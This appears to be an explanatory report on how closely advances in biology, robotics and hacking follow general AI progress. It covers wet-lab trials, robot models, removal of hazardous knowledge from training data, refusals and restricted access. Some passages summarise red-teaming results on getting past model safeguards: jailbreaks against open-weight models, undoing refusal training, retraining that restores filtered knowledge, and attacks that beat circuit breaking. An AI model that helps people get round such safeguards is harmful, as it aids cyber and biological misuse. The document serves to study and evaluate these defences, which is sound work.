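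Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. Virologists, who were furthest off, expected 30% and 40%.

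The trial clearly disproved the forecast that about a quarter of the AI group would finish. It is much weaker evidence against the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate. So few people finished in either group that the data fit AI multiplying the rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

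Even so, the laboratory and computer-based studies used models from the same period. These models made novices about three and a half times as accurate on computer tasks but had no measurable effect on finishing the laboratory workflow.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something or watching someone else do it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Many participants also didn't make full use of the AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photo, although they could have used a model to check whether their cells looked healthy.

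But some of the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors. For DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group did worse, models recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method. Models from 2026 give correct advice more often. Better AI therefore lowers this part of the barrier, although nobody can tell from the old conversations how many more participants would have finished with better advice.

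### Laboratories that need fewer skilled hands

Automation could make the participants' clumsiness irrelevant. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria. It proposed eight to ten variations at a time, and scientists tested them and gave the model the results. After five rounds, and a separate set of tests on how to handle the bacteria, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

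This doesn't mean research became 79 times faster. Most of the gain came from one simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new DNA-joining reaction to replace the usual one for most purposes. The more relevant result is that the model kept improving an experiment without scientific guidance from people, who did only the physical work.

A robot then did some of that work, following a method written in plain English. It measured a 2.13-fold improvement from one of GPT-5's changes, compared with 2.39-fold when people ran the same test. Its results were good enough to show which method was better, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did.

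The protein projects of 2026 paid other companies to do laboratory work. OpenAI sent its designs to Onava, and Anthropic used two testing companies. A customer needs money and a file of sequences but no laboratory skill. For ordinary research, these companies can already replace skilled laboratory staff, at least for standard tests. A criminal would have more trouble using them, because a company can check what it is being asked to make.

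AI agents are still mediocre at deciding which experiment to run next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. However, the criteria reflect what the laboratory did, so an agent with a different but equally good plan would lose points.

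Agents seem able to learn from results. Earlier studies disagreed, but *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that models from several families chose better genes to test when they could see the outcomes of previous rounds. The best approach used a language model for the early rounds and a specialised model for the later ones. Raw results can be messy, so OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests based on charts and images from published papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists see every day.

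Automation should increase pass-through, even if the robots themselves don't depend on new AI. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks: 10 for background research, 20 for design, 20 for making the material, 30 for testing and 20 for scaling up. The team works in rounds that mix all five kinds of work. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Weeks without new AI | Weeks with new AI | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
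| AI makes research and design ten times faster | 100 | 73 | 0.27 |
| The same, and ordinary robots halve making and testing | 75 | 48 | 0.36 |
| The same, but the robots work only with the new AI | 100 | 48 | 0.52 |

In the second row, the robots shorten the slow part of the project, so research and design take up a larger share of the remaining time and a delay to AI matters more. In the third row, the same delay also holds up the robots.

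Robots can work all night and run many experiments at once, but they can't do much to shorten biological waiting times. Cells still take time to divide, and a safety trial that follows patients for two years can't finish sooner. Binding to its target is only the first test for a new protein. Before it can become a medicine, researchers have to find out whether it binds to anything else, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe. None of the experiments with AI-designed proteins got that far. There is also very little evidence on whether AI speeds up production at scale.

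### What tests on beginners miss

A trained biologist can recognise bad advice, ask a better question and then do the step properly, so results from beginners may be a poor guide to how much AI helps professionals. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results look worse than those reported for AI working with trained researchers. One such report, Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, describes Biomni, a biomedical research assistant that Stanford scientists developed.

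The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that scientists from neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, AI will help people with some training before it helps beginners, and a trial with beginners will detect the effect late. This matters for misuse as well as medicine, because an attacker may be a trained scientist. The FBI, for example, blamed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States on a government biodefence researcher.

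The gap between computer work and bench work affects experts too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Trials with experts would be better evidence, but they are harder to run. METR's post, by a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, explains that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Novice trials remain useful because there are many more novices than virologists.

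### A loose tie or a short lag

This evidence could mean that laboratory work is a lasting bottleneck that keeps progress in biology from closely following progress in AI, or that AI's help with laboratory work is just a year or two behind its help with computer-based tasks. The history of computer-based tests supports the second interpretation. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit for planning biological threats, too small to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit with mid-2025 models, although on different tasks. The disappointing laboratory result could become outdated in the same way, especially since wrong advice caused some of the failures.

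The forecasters didn't expect this. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would finish the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. But they made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often the old models had been wrong. The forecasters had also misjudged the first trial.

The short-lag reading is probably right about advice and at least partly right about skilled lab work, some of which companies and robots can now do. It is less convincing about waiting time. A beginner who fails because of bad advice may succeed as soon as a better model comes out, so delaying AI by a year could delay that person's success by nearly a year. The same delay would hardly affect a drug company in the middle of a long safety trial. How much a delay in AI delays biology therefore depends on who is doing the work and which step is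 holding them up.

Repeating the trial with current models would help show how fast the gap is closing for beginners. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year. If a quarter of the AI group finished this time and the internet group stayed at around 7%, it would be hard to argue that laboratory skill is only loosely tied to AI.

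## Robots: shared models, separate hardware and data

Robots could take over much of the bench work that slows biology down, and a lot of other physical work. Part of what they need now comes from the same kind of model that writes code and answers questions. They also need motors, hands and practice using them, which these models don't supply, so better AI may improve robots less than it improves hacking tools.

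### From a general model to a robot model

Many new robot control systems start from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text and can, for example, describe a photo of a kitchen. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model by extending it to output movements and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model combines Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters, with a network of 860 million parameters that produces motor commands. It receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". It outputs the next 50 steps of movement, or one second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before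 switching to a newer plan.

Much of the training data comes from demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely. Ai and colleagues added the robots' own attempts (including failures), videos of people doing tasks, and ordinary web data. They labelled recordings with their speed, quality and mistakes, and at run time prompted the model for top quality and no mistakes. The labels let the model keep improving at folding laundry as they added poorer recordings, which could otherwise make it worse. Many developers also train in simulation, where practice is cheap and can't damage the robot, though simulated cloth doesn't behave exactly like real cloth.

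*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. A reasoning model plans the task and tracks its progress, while a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement.

### Whether a better general model makes a better robot

Knowledge of what things are and what they are for carries over well from general training to robots. π0.7 can respond to a request for "the object I would use to eat soup" because its general training covered spoons and soup. Knowledge of how hard to grip the spoon carries over less well. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that web data helps robots follow unfamiliar instructions, but that their precision still depends on data from handling objects.

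Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested how much the choice of general model matters. They turned nine open-weight models into robot controllers in the same way, trained them on the same robot data and compared them in three simulated environments. These are four of the nine:

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin, average tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv, success | Libero, success |
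|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Models that were better at answering questions about images did better on Calvin, but the other two environments showed no clear relationship. Each SimplerEnv figure comes from only 96 attempts, so small differences mean little. General training was still essential, because controllers trained from scratch failed badly on Calvin and SimplerEnv.

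Teaching a model to answer questions about robots didn't help it control one either. One set of questions raised the model's score on similar questions by 60% but slightly worsened its control of the robot. Vision was the bigger problem, apparently because the features a model uses to describe pictures aren't good enough to guide a gripper. When the researchers kept the vision part of a model fixed during robot training, success on SimplerEnv fell from 55% to 13% for one model and from 47% to 26% for another.

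*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the planner and the controller separately, mostly on simulated tabletop tasks. Three sizes of Gemini 2.5 performed about equally well as the planner when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped at every size where a comparison was possible, especially on long tasks. A larger controller model also helped considerably. Telling the planner which objects were touching improved results too, so Hu and colleagues suggest that touch sensors could be important.

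Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may have been too easy to need a big planner. But *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) also found, in tests on real robots, that a larger base model wasn't always better. Only one of the three base models ever managed to fold a shirt, and a different one did best on more structured tasks.

If these results hold, delaying the next leading general model would have little effect on this kind of robot, because the base models are small and anyone can already download them. Gemma 3 was about a year old when Physical Intelligence published π0.7.

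*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets leading general models control a robot arm without any robot training. The model picks from a short list of small actions, such as moving one step in some direction or closing the gripper. Ordinary software converts each choice into motor commands, and the model gets new images before choosing again. Chen and colleagues report that this beat representative vision-language-action models and other systems that use a general model as an agent. A robot controlled this way could improve with every new general model, which would tie progress in robotics much more closely to progress in general AI. But consulting a large model every few centimetres is slow, and small steps don't suit tasks that need speed or continuous contact.

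### The shortage of robot data

More robot data has helped more consistently than a better general model. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested models trained on different amounts of data, using tasks outside their training. Success on one robot rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 27.3% with 5,000 hours and 44.1% with 30,000, so a hundred times more data made the robot about 2.6 times as successful. The comparison didn't hold computing power constant, which may account for part of the gain.

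The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%. The first model was much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Physical Intelligence also found that adding data from a partner company's robots to an earlier model's training cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by half.

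Robot developers have no internet-sized collection of robot recordings to download. The largest collection mentioned in *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, is more than 270,000 hours, reported by the company Generalist AI. A fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could record 270,000 hours in 16 months. Overcoming the shortage therefore depends largely on money and on finding enough different places and tasks. The shortage should ease as companies deploy more robots, since robots also produce data while they work.

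Developers are finding ways to train robots with less data. *Physical AI* reports that a pretrained robot model can use a third to a fifth of the task data and still match a model trained for a single task. This advantage may not last once data is plentiful. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that, on a cheap robot arm, a model with no pretraining did at least as well as a pretrained one from 100 demonstrations onwards. Parada says that Google DeepMind's smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

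Video of people may be the best substitute for robot data. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added up to 7,831 hours of first-person video, labelled with hand movements. Success on four real tasks rose with every increase. Physical Intelligence found that its models learn more from such video as their robot training becomes more varied, so the two kinds of data seem to work best together.

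Robotics is easier to slow separately than hacking because so much of the data it needs has to come from robots or specially labelled video. A company could stop collecting this data without making its chatbots any worse, though that would slow robotics less where cheap video of people can be used instead.

Robots can already use skills learned on other machines. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded shirts on a large industrial robot with an 80% success rate, although the company had no recordings of that robot handling laundry. Ten experienced human operators, also using the robot to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

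Reliability is a bigger obstacle. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60–80% on unfamiliar ones. A household robot with a 90% chance of completing each of ten chores will finish all ten only 35% of the time. Results are better in narrow jobs. Ultra, a customer of Physical Intelligence, ran a robot for a full shift of packing real orders at 96.4% autonomy, though someone still had to be available for the rest.

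### Project Fetch

General models can also help by writing a robot's software. Anthropic tested this in August 2025 with a four-legged robot that, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*, costs $16,900. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how the company randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had a day to program the robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude.

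The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot's sensors, where the other team got so stuck that the organisers gave them a hint. The team without Claude was faster at some other tasks, including writing the program that let a person steer the robot. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

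Anthropic repeated the programming tasks in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, compare the total times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished:

| Who did the programming | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

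A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.1, the model from the first experiment, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve robotics skills and that the gain came from general scaling. For this kind of work, pass-through from general AI is probably close to 1.

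But Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but pushed it with poor control, whereas people steering by hand could notice the ball drifting and correct their next move. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch, and Ilie and colleagues think current models probably could too, with more time and better supporting software. Even then, the models would not have handled the hardest part of control, walking, which the manufacturer had already taught the robot.

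### Building enough robots

Robots need motors, gears and batteries, which software doesn't supply. The five-fingered hand in Google DeepMind's demonstrations has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and someone has to manufacture a hand that can make those movements thousands of times a day without breaking. A bigger battery lets a robot work longer but adds weight that the motors have to carry.

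Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation forecasts growth of 5–10% a year in China through 2029.

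The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 global robotics trends 2026* puts the value of a year's factory robot installations at $16.7 billion. If that figure is for 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots, the average price was about $31,000. Shipments of robots for professional services, such as moving goods around a warehouse, are growing faster. The federation (2026) counted almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%.

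Suppose that somebody finishes perfect robot software today, and that it works on all 5 million industrial robots. (It wouldn't, because many of them are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a fixed movement.) The time the fleet takes to grow from N₀ to N robots at a yearly growth rate *g* is

t = ln(N ÷ N₀) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Reaching 100 million robots means multiplying the fleet by 20. At 9% annual growth, that would take about 35 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 1.09). At $31,000 each, the extra 95 million robots would cost $2.9 trillion, about 176 times yearly spending on industrial robots, though mass production would surely lower the price.

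Good software would also increase demand, so growth would probably speed up. The table shows how long the fleet takes to reach 100 million at higher growth rates, and how much later it gets there if the software arrives a year late and growth stays at 9% in the meantime:

| Growth once the software arrives | Time from 5 million to 100 million | Effect of a one-year software delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (no change) | 35 years | none |
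| 25% | 13 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 7 years | 9 months |
| 100% | 4 years | 11 months |

Robots can therefore depend heavily on AI progress even when the hardware takes many years to catch up. At 25% growth, the fleet needs 13 years after the software is ready, but the pass-through is still 0.61. Manufacturers expand faster once the software is ready, so delaying the software delays that faster growth. Pass-through would be lower if manufacturers expanded early because they expected good software.

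### If AI runs the factories

In the table, human managers and workers achieve the growth. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could make growth much faster. In the first stage, AI would design the products, plan the factories and give human workers step-by-step instructions. Forethought said this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Forethought estimated that such an economy could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology, and faster as the technology improved.

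The last row of the table shows doubling every year, which leads to 100 million robots in about four years. Vehicle manufacturers could provide a head start. They make roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so if they converted a tenth of that capacity and built one robot in place of each vehicle, they would produce 9 million robots a year, 15 times the number of industrial robots installed in 2025.

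The argument's weakest assumption is that everything else can keep up. Robot factories need metals, chips, electricity and machine tools, and as in the elasticity model, output would soon depend on whichever grew slowest. New mines and power lines also need permits and construction time. AI could help people find substitutes, but engineers would still have to test a new gearbox long enough to know that it lasts.

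Current figures show no sign of yearly doubling, but they aren't strong evidence against Forethought's argument, which concerns what happens after AI can do nearly all design and management. There is little direct evidence about that. Project Fetch tested only the use of an existing robot, and Ilie and colleagues call for more research on whether models can design robotic systems. They also warn against ruling it out, since models building their own software tools might once have seemed just as far-fetched.

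### Drones, where the hardware is already cheap

Small attack drones don't require a new industry, because factories already make them by the million. The ones both sides fly in the war in Ukraine often cost only a few hundred dollars. The price of one Project Fetch robot dog would buy 33 drones at $500 each. A pilot usually steers the drone by live video, so jamming the radio link can make it miss. Software that locks onto the target and flies the last stretch without the pilot avoids this problem.

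An army that already has drones with suitable cameras and processors can install self-guiding software in days. Because it isn't waiting for hardware, a one-year delay in the software would delay its self-guiding drones by about a year. A drone looks the same from the outside with or without the software, which makes arms control harder.

Following a vehicle across a video image takes only a small specialised model running on a cheap chip, so slowing the leading general-purpose models would probably do little to delay this ability. Slowing them could have more effect on harder tasks, such as finding targets without a pilot or coordinating a large group of drones, and on writing the software.

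Armies also have a substitute for some of this autonomy. Pilots control some drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone, and radio jamming can't affect it. The cable limits the drone's range and each flight still needs a pilot, but self-guiding software becomes less urgent.

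## Removing a skill from a model, or limiting who can use it

Unlike robot hardware, hacking skill and biological knowledge come inside the model, so anyone who wants to hold them back while AI advances has to change the model or control its use. A developer can leave a subject out of the training data, stop rewarding it during reinforcement learning, make the model refuse questions about it, or offer the model only to selected customers. In biology, others can also intervene later, because the user still has to buy materials such as DNA.

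Changing a model's training can prevent it from ever learning a skill. Refusals, restricted access and checks on materials leave the skill in the model and delay its use.

### What Moonshot took out

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is the best public test of removing hacking skill from a leading model. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to some security material in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the final reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between the initial training on text and code and the reinforcement learning.

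Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. For comparison, it also trained a version without these cuts. It then tested both on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

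| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new model scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor without the cuts and 47.7 points higher with them, so 83% of the improvement remained (47.7 ÷ 57.2).

That figure slightly understates the effect of the cuts, because scores bunch up near the top of a test. The share of tasks failed doubled, from 9.5% for the uncut version to 19% for the released one. If all tasks were equally hard and the three attempts were independent (neither is really true), K3 would succeed on about 13% of single attempts, the uncut version on 54% and the released version on 43%. By that measure, the released version kept a little over 70% of the gain.

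Moonshot had released K3 about 14 weeks earlier. If the skill grew evenly over those weeks, the cuts set it back by two to four weeks. The effect on the public was probably even smaller, since DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released version. If Moonshot had released the uncut version, it would have beaten DeepSeek's score by less than five points.

Moonshot had the fairly modest aim of not publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

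### How much this says about coupling

The result suggests that coding and hacking skills are closely linked, though there are other explanations. Moonshot removed the security material, but its model still gained most of the new hacking skill. Much the same happened with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says had no security tasks in its training.

The cuts covered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3, and that base model was presumably trained on a lot of text about security before Moonshot started filtering. The filter may also have missed some material, and the later training still included ordinary debugging.

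K3.1 Pro also had much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task, and K3 had been poor at long tasks in the joint British and American evaluation. Some of the remaining 47.7 points could therefore come from better persistence on long tasks rather than better coding, which would still be a form of coupling, but to a different skill.

This is Moonshot's own test, and it gives the model a known flaw and a hint. Finding unknown flaws might depend more, or less, on the material that Moonshot removed. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the skill came from broad coding data. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because Moonshot removed the material from both stages at once, its comparison can't separate what the model learned by reading about security from what it learned by practising.

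The cuts don't seem to have badly damaged the model's other skills. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it led all open-weight models on an outside index of general ability in early December. These scores are for the released version only, so the exact loss in ability from the cuts is unknown. A company that had both versions could quickly settle this by publishing the coding scores of each.

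A better experiment would filter security text from the very beginning of training. Researchers have done that in biology, with much smaller models.

### Leaving out biological knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on all the text and others on a version without biology documents that could help someone build a weapon.

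To find those documents, they had another AI model list technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers. A simple search then picked out every document containing at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the initial training text. The strictest filter discarded them all. A gentler one, which they used only in the last phase of training, passed them to a small AI classifier, which put back the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

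They measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues also used. The original version is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, close to the 50% at which the researchers stopped improving their unfiltered model. They therefore removed the questions that other models could guess without reading them. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

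O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss in the models' abilities outside biology, which they tested with common-sense questions, reading comprehension and a broad exam covering subjects such as law and history.

O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their checks for side effects because those subjects overlap so much with the hazardous material. This was sensible for measuring whether the filter worked, but it means their finding of no loss applies only to subjects less related to that material. A vaccine researcher would probably find the filtered model noticeably worse.

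So filtering almost eliminated the target knowledge in biology but only somewhat reduced the target skill in hacking. Part of the reason is probably that a model can't work out from general principles which mutations scientists have observed in a particular virus, so it has to read about them. But a model that understands programs can often work out an exploit without having seen it before.

But the two experiments differ in more than their subjects. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training data from the start and tested whether a small model could recall facts. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training and tested whether a very large model could carry out a task. A large model with a gap in its virology might fill some of it by reasoning from other biology it has learned. The claim that biology is easier to remove is plausible, but it will remain unproven until someone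 runs the same experiment on both subjects.

### A gap in a genome model

Developers can keep a subject out of a specialised model much more cleanly than out of a general one. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, learned from DNA sequences the way a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

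The omission worked as intended. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the missing viruses and how mutations affect their proteins. It was still good at other tasks, such as judging which mutations in the human gene BRCA1 are likely to cause disease. Researchers have also used Evo models to design working viruses that attack bacteria, which may one day help treat infections that resist antibiotics.

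The exclusion again hinders the most closely related useful work. Vaccine designers study the viruses that were left out, and many gene therapies use a harmless virus to carry the new gene into a patient's cells, so these researchers need another tool. The exclusion affects everyone else very little, so it is one of the clearer examples of holding back one part of a field while the rest goes ahead.

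### What filtering can't prevent

Further training can restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a language model or genome model, which matters most when anyone can download the weights. Filtering the training data still makes that knowledge harder to restore. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Filtering protects fairly well against casual misuse, but less well against a group with money, data and expertise.

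A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the hazardous questions. A model that can search the web may therefore be able to find what was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the AI adds little in such cases, because the user could have searched for the same passage. This is a fair point for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a project that requires finding and combining fifty of them. In the trials with novices, much of AI's help seems to have been in finding the right information.

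The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, thinking that a model with false beliefs would be harder to teach real biology than a model with none. This did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the fake documents taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess better.

A model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. The company could train the model without the hazardous material, then connect it to a library containing that material only for verified researchers, such as those at a vaccine laboratory.

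### What the finished model will answer

Most developers leave the skill in the model and try to stop the model from helping people who would misuse it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and those that run it on their own servers can add filters, monitor conversations and ban users.

These safeguards don't change what a model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

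Safeguards hold much better on closed models. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is comparing its own models with a competitor's, but others have reported similar weaknesses. The previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking and hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

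Training Zhipu's model to refuse more often would not have been enough, because people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily, according to AISI. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stronger method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. It matched filtering on simple questions but quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on harmless, unrelated text, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident.

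One advantage of circuit breaking over filtering is that it makes the model worse at using hazardous passages that someone supplies. The two methods together resisted more kinds of attack than either alone, but O'Brien and colleagues found a combination of attacks that beat them both.

### Who gets the model first

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

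Anthropic treated its next model the same way. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that only a small number of companies in the Glasswing programme could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, was sold more widely. The decision was no longer entirely Anthropic's, as the US government was still debating in June how the company should release both models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI has sorted its customers in a similar way, with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version meant for defenders that answers security questions more readily.

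The organisations most likely to get trusted access are large and well known, and they already have security teams. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a code library may have to wait until the model, or one like it, is available to everybody, including attackers.

### How long restricted access lasts

Restricted access keeps a skill from outsiders only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good. The usual lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough upper limit on how long a company can keep a skill from people it doesn't trust.

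Raschka measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the day the weights of an open model with that score became public. AISI makes a similar comparison using only hacking tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes one using Epoch AI's security index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

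| Source and models | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, open models in general | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days |
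| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days |

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking than for general ability, and it depends on the test. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short security tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer long attacks and gives that result less weight.

Glasswing offers a direct check on the delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the kind of model they had worried about because, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete exploits by itself. That would put the delay at about four months.

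Barry's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months suggests the delay was longer. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 in August was level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Perhaps GLM-5.3 does the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well. At that lag, an open model wouldn't fully match Mythos Preview until October or November. A reasonable guess is that Glasswing could keep the full skill out of general circulation for four to seven months.

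This is still an upper limit on what the programme achieved. Without it, Anthropic would presumably have sold Mythos Preview with safeguards, so attackers would not have had unrestricted use of it in April either. In July, the company also began selling Opus 5, which was about as good at attacking a small network.

Four to seven months helps defenders if they use the time to fix flaws, because far more flaws had been found than fixed when Anthropic announced the model.

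The delays also don't accumulate from one model to the next. If closed models keep improving and open ones stay five months behind, attackers who rely on open models stay five months behind too. By AISI's earlier estimate, the length of security tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months limits open models to tasks between 36% and 55% as long as the best closed models can complete, which is a real handicap but not a large one.

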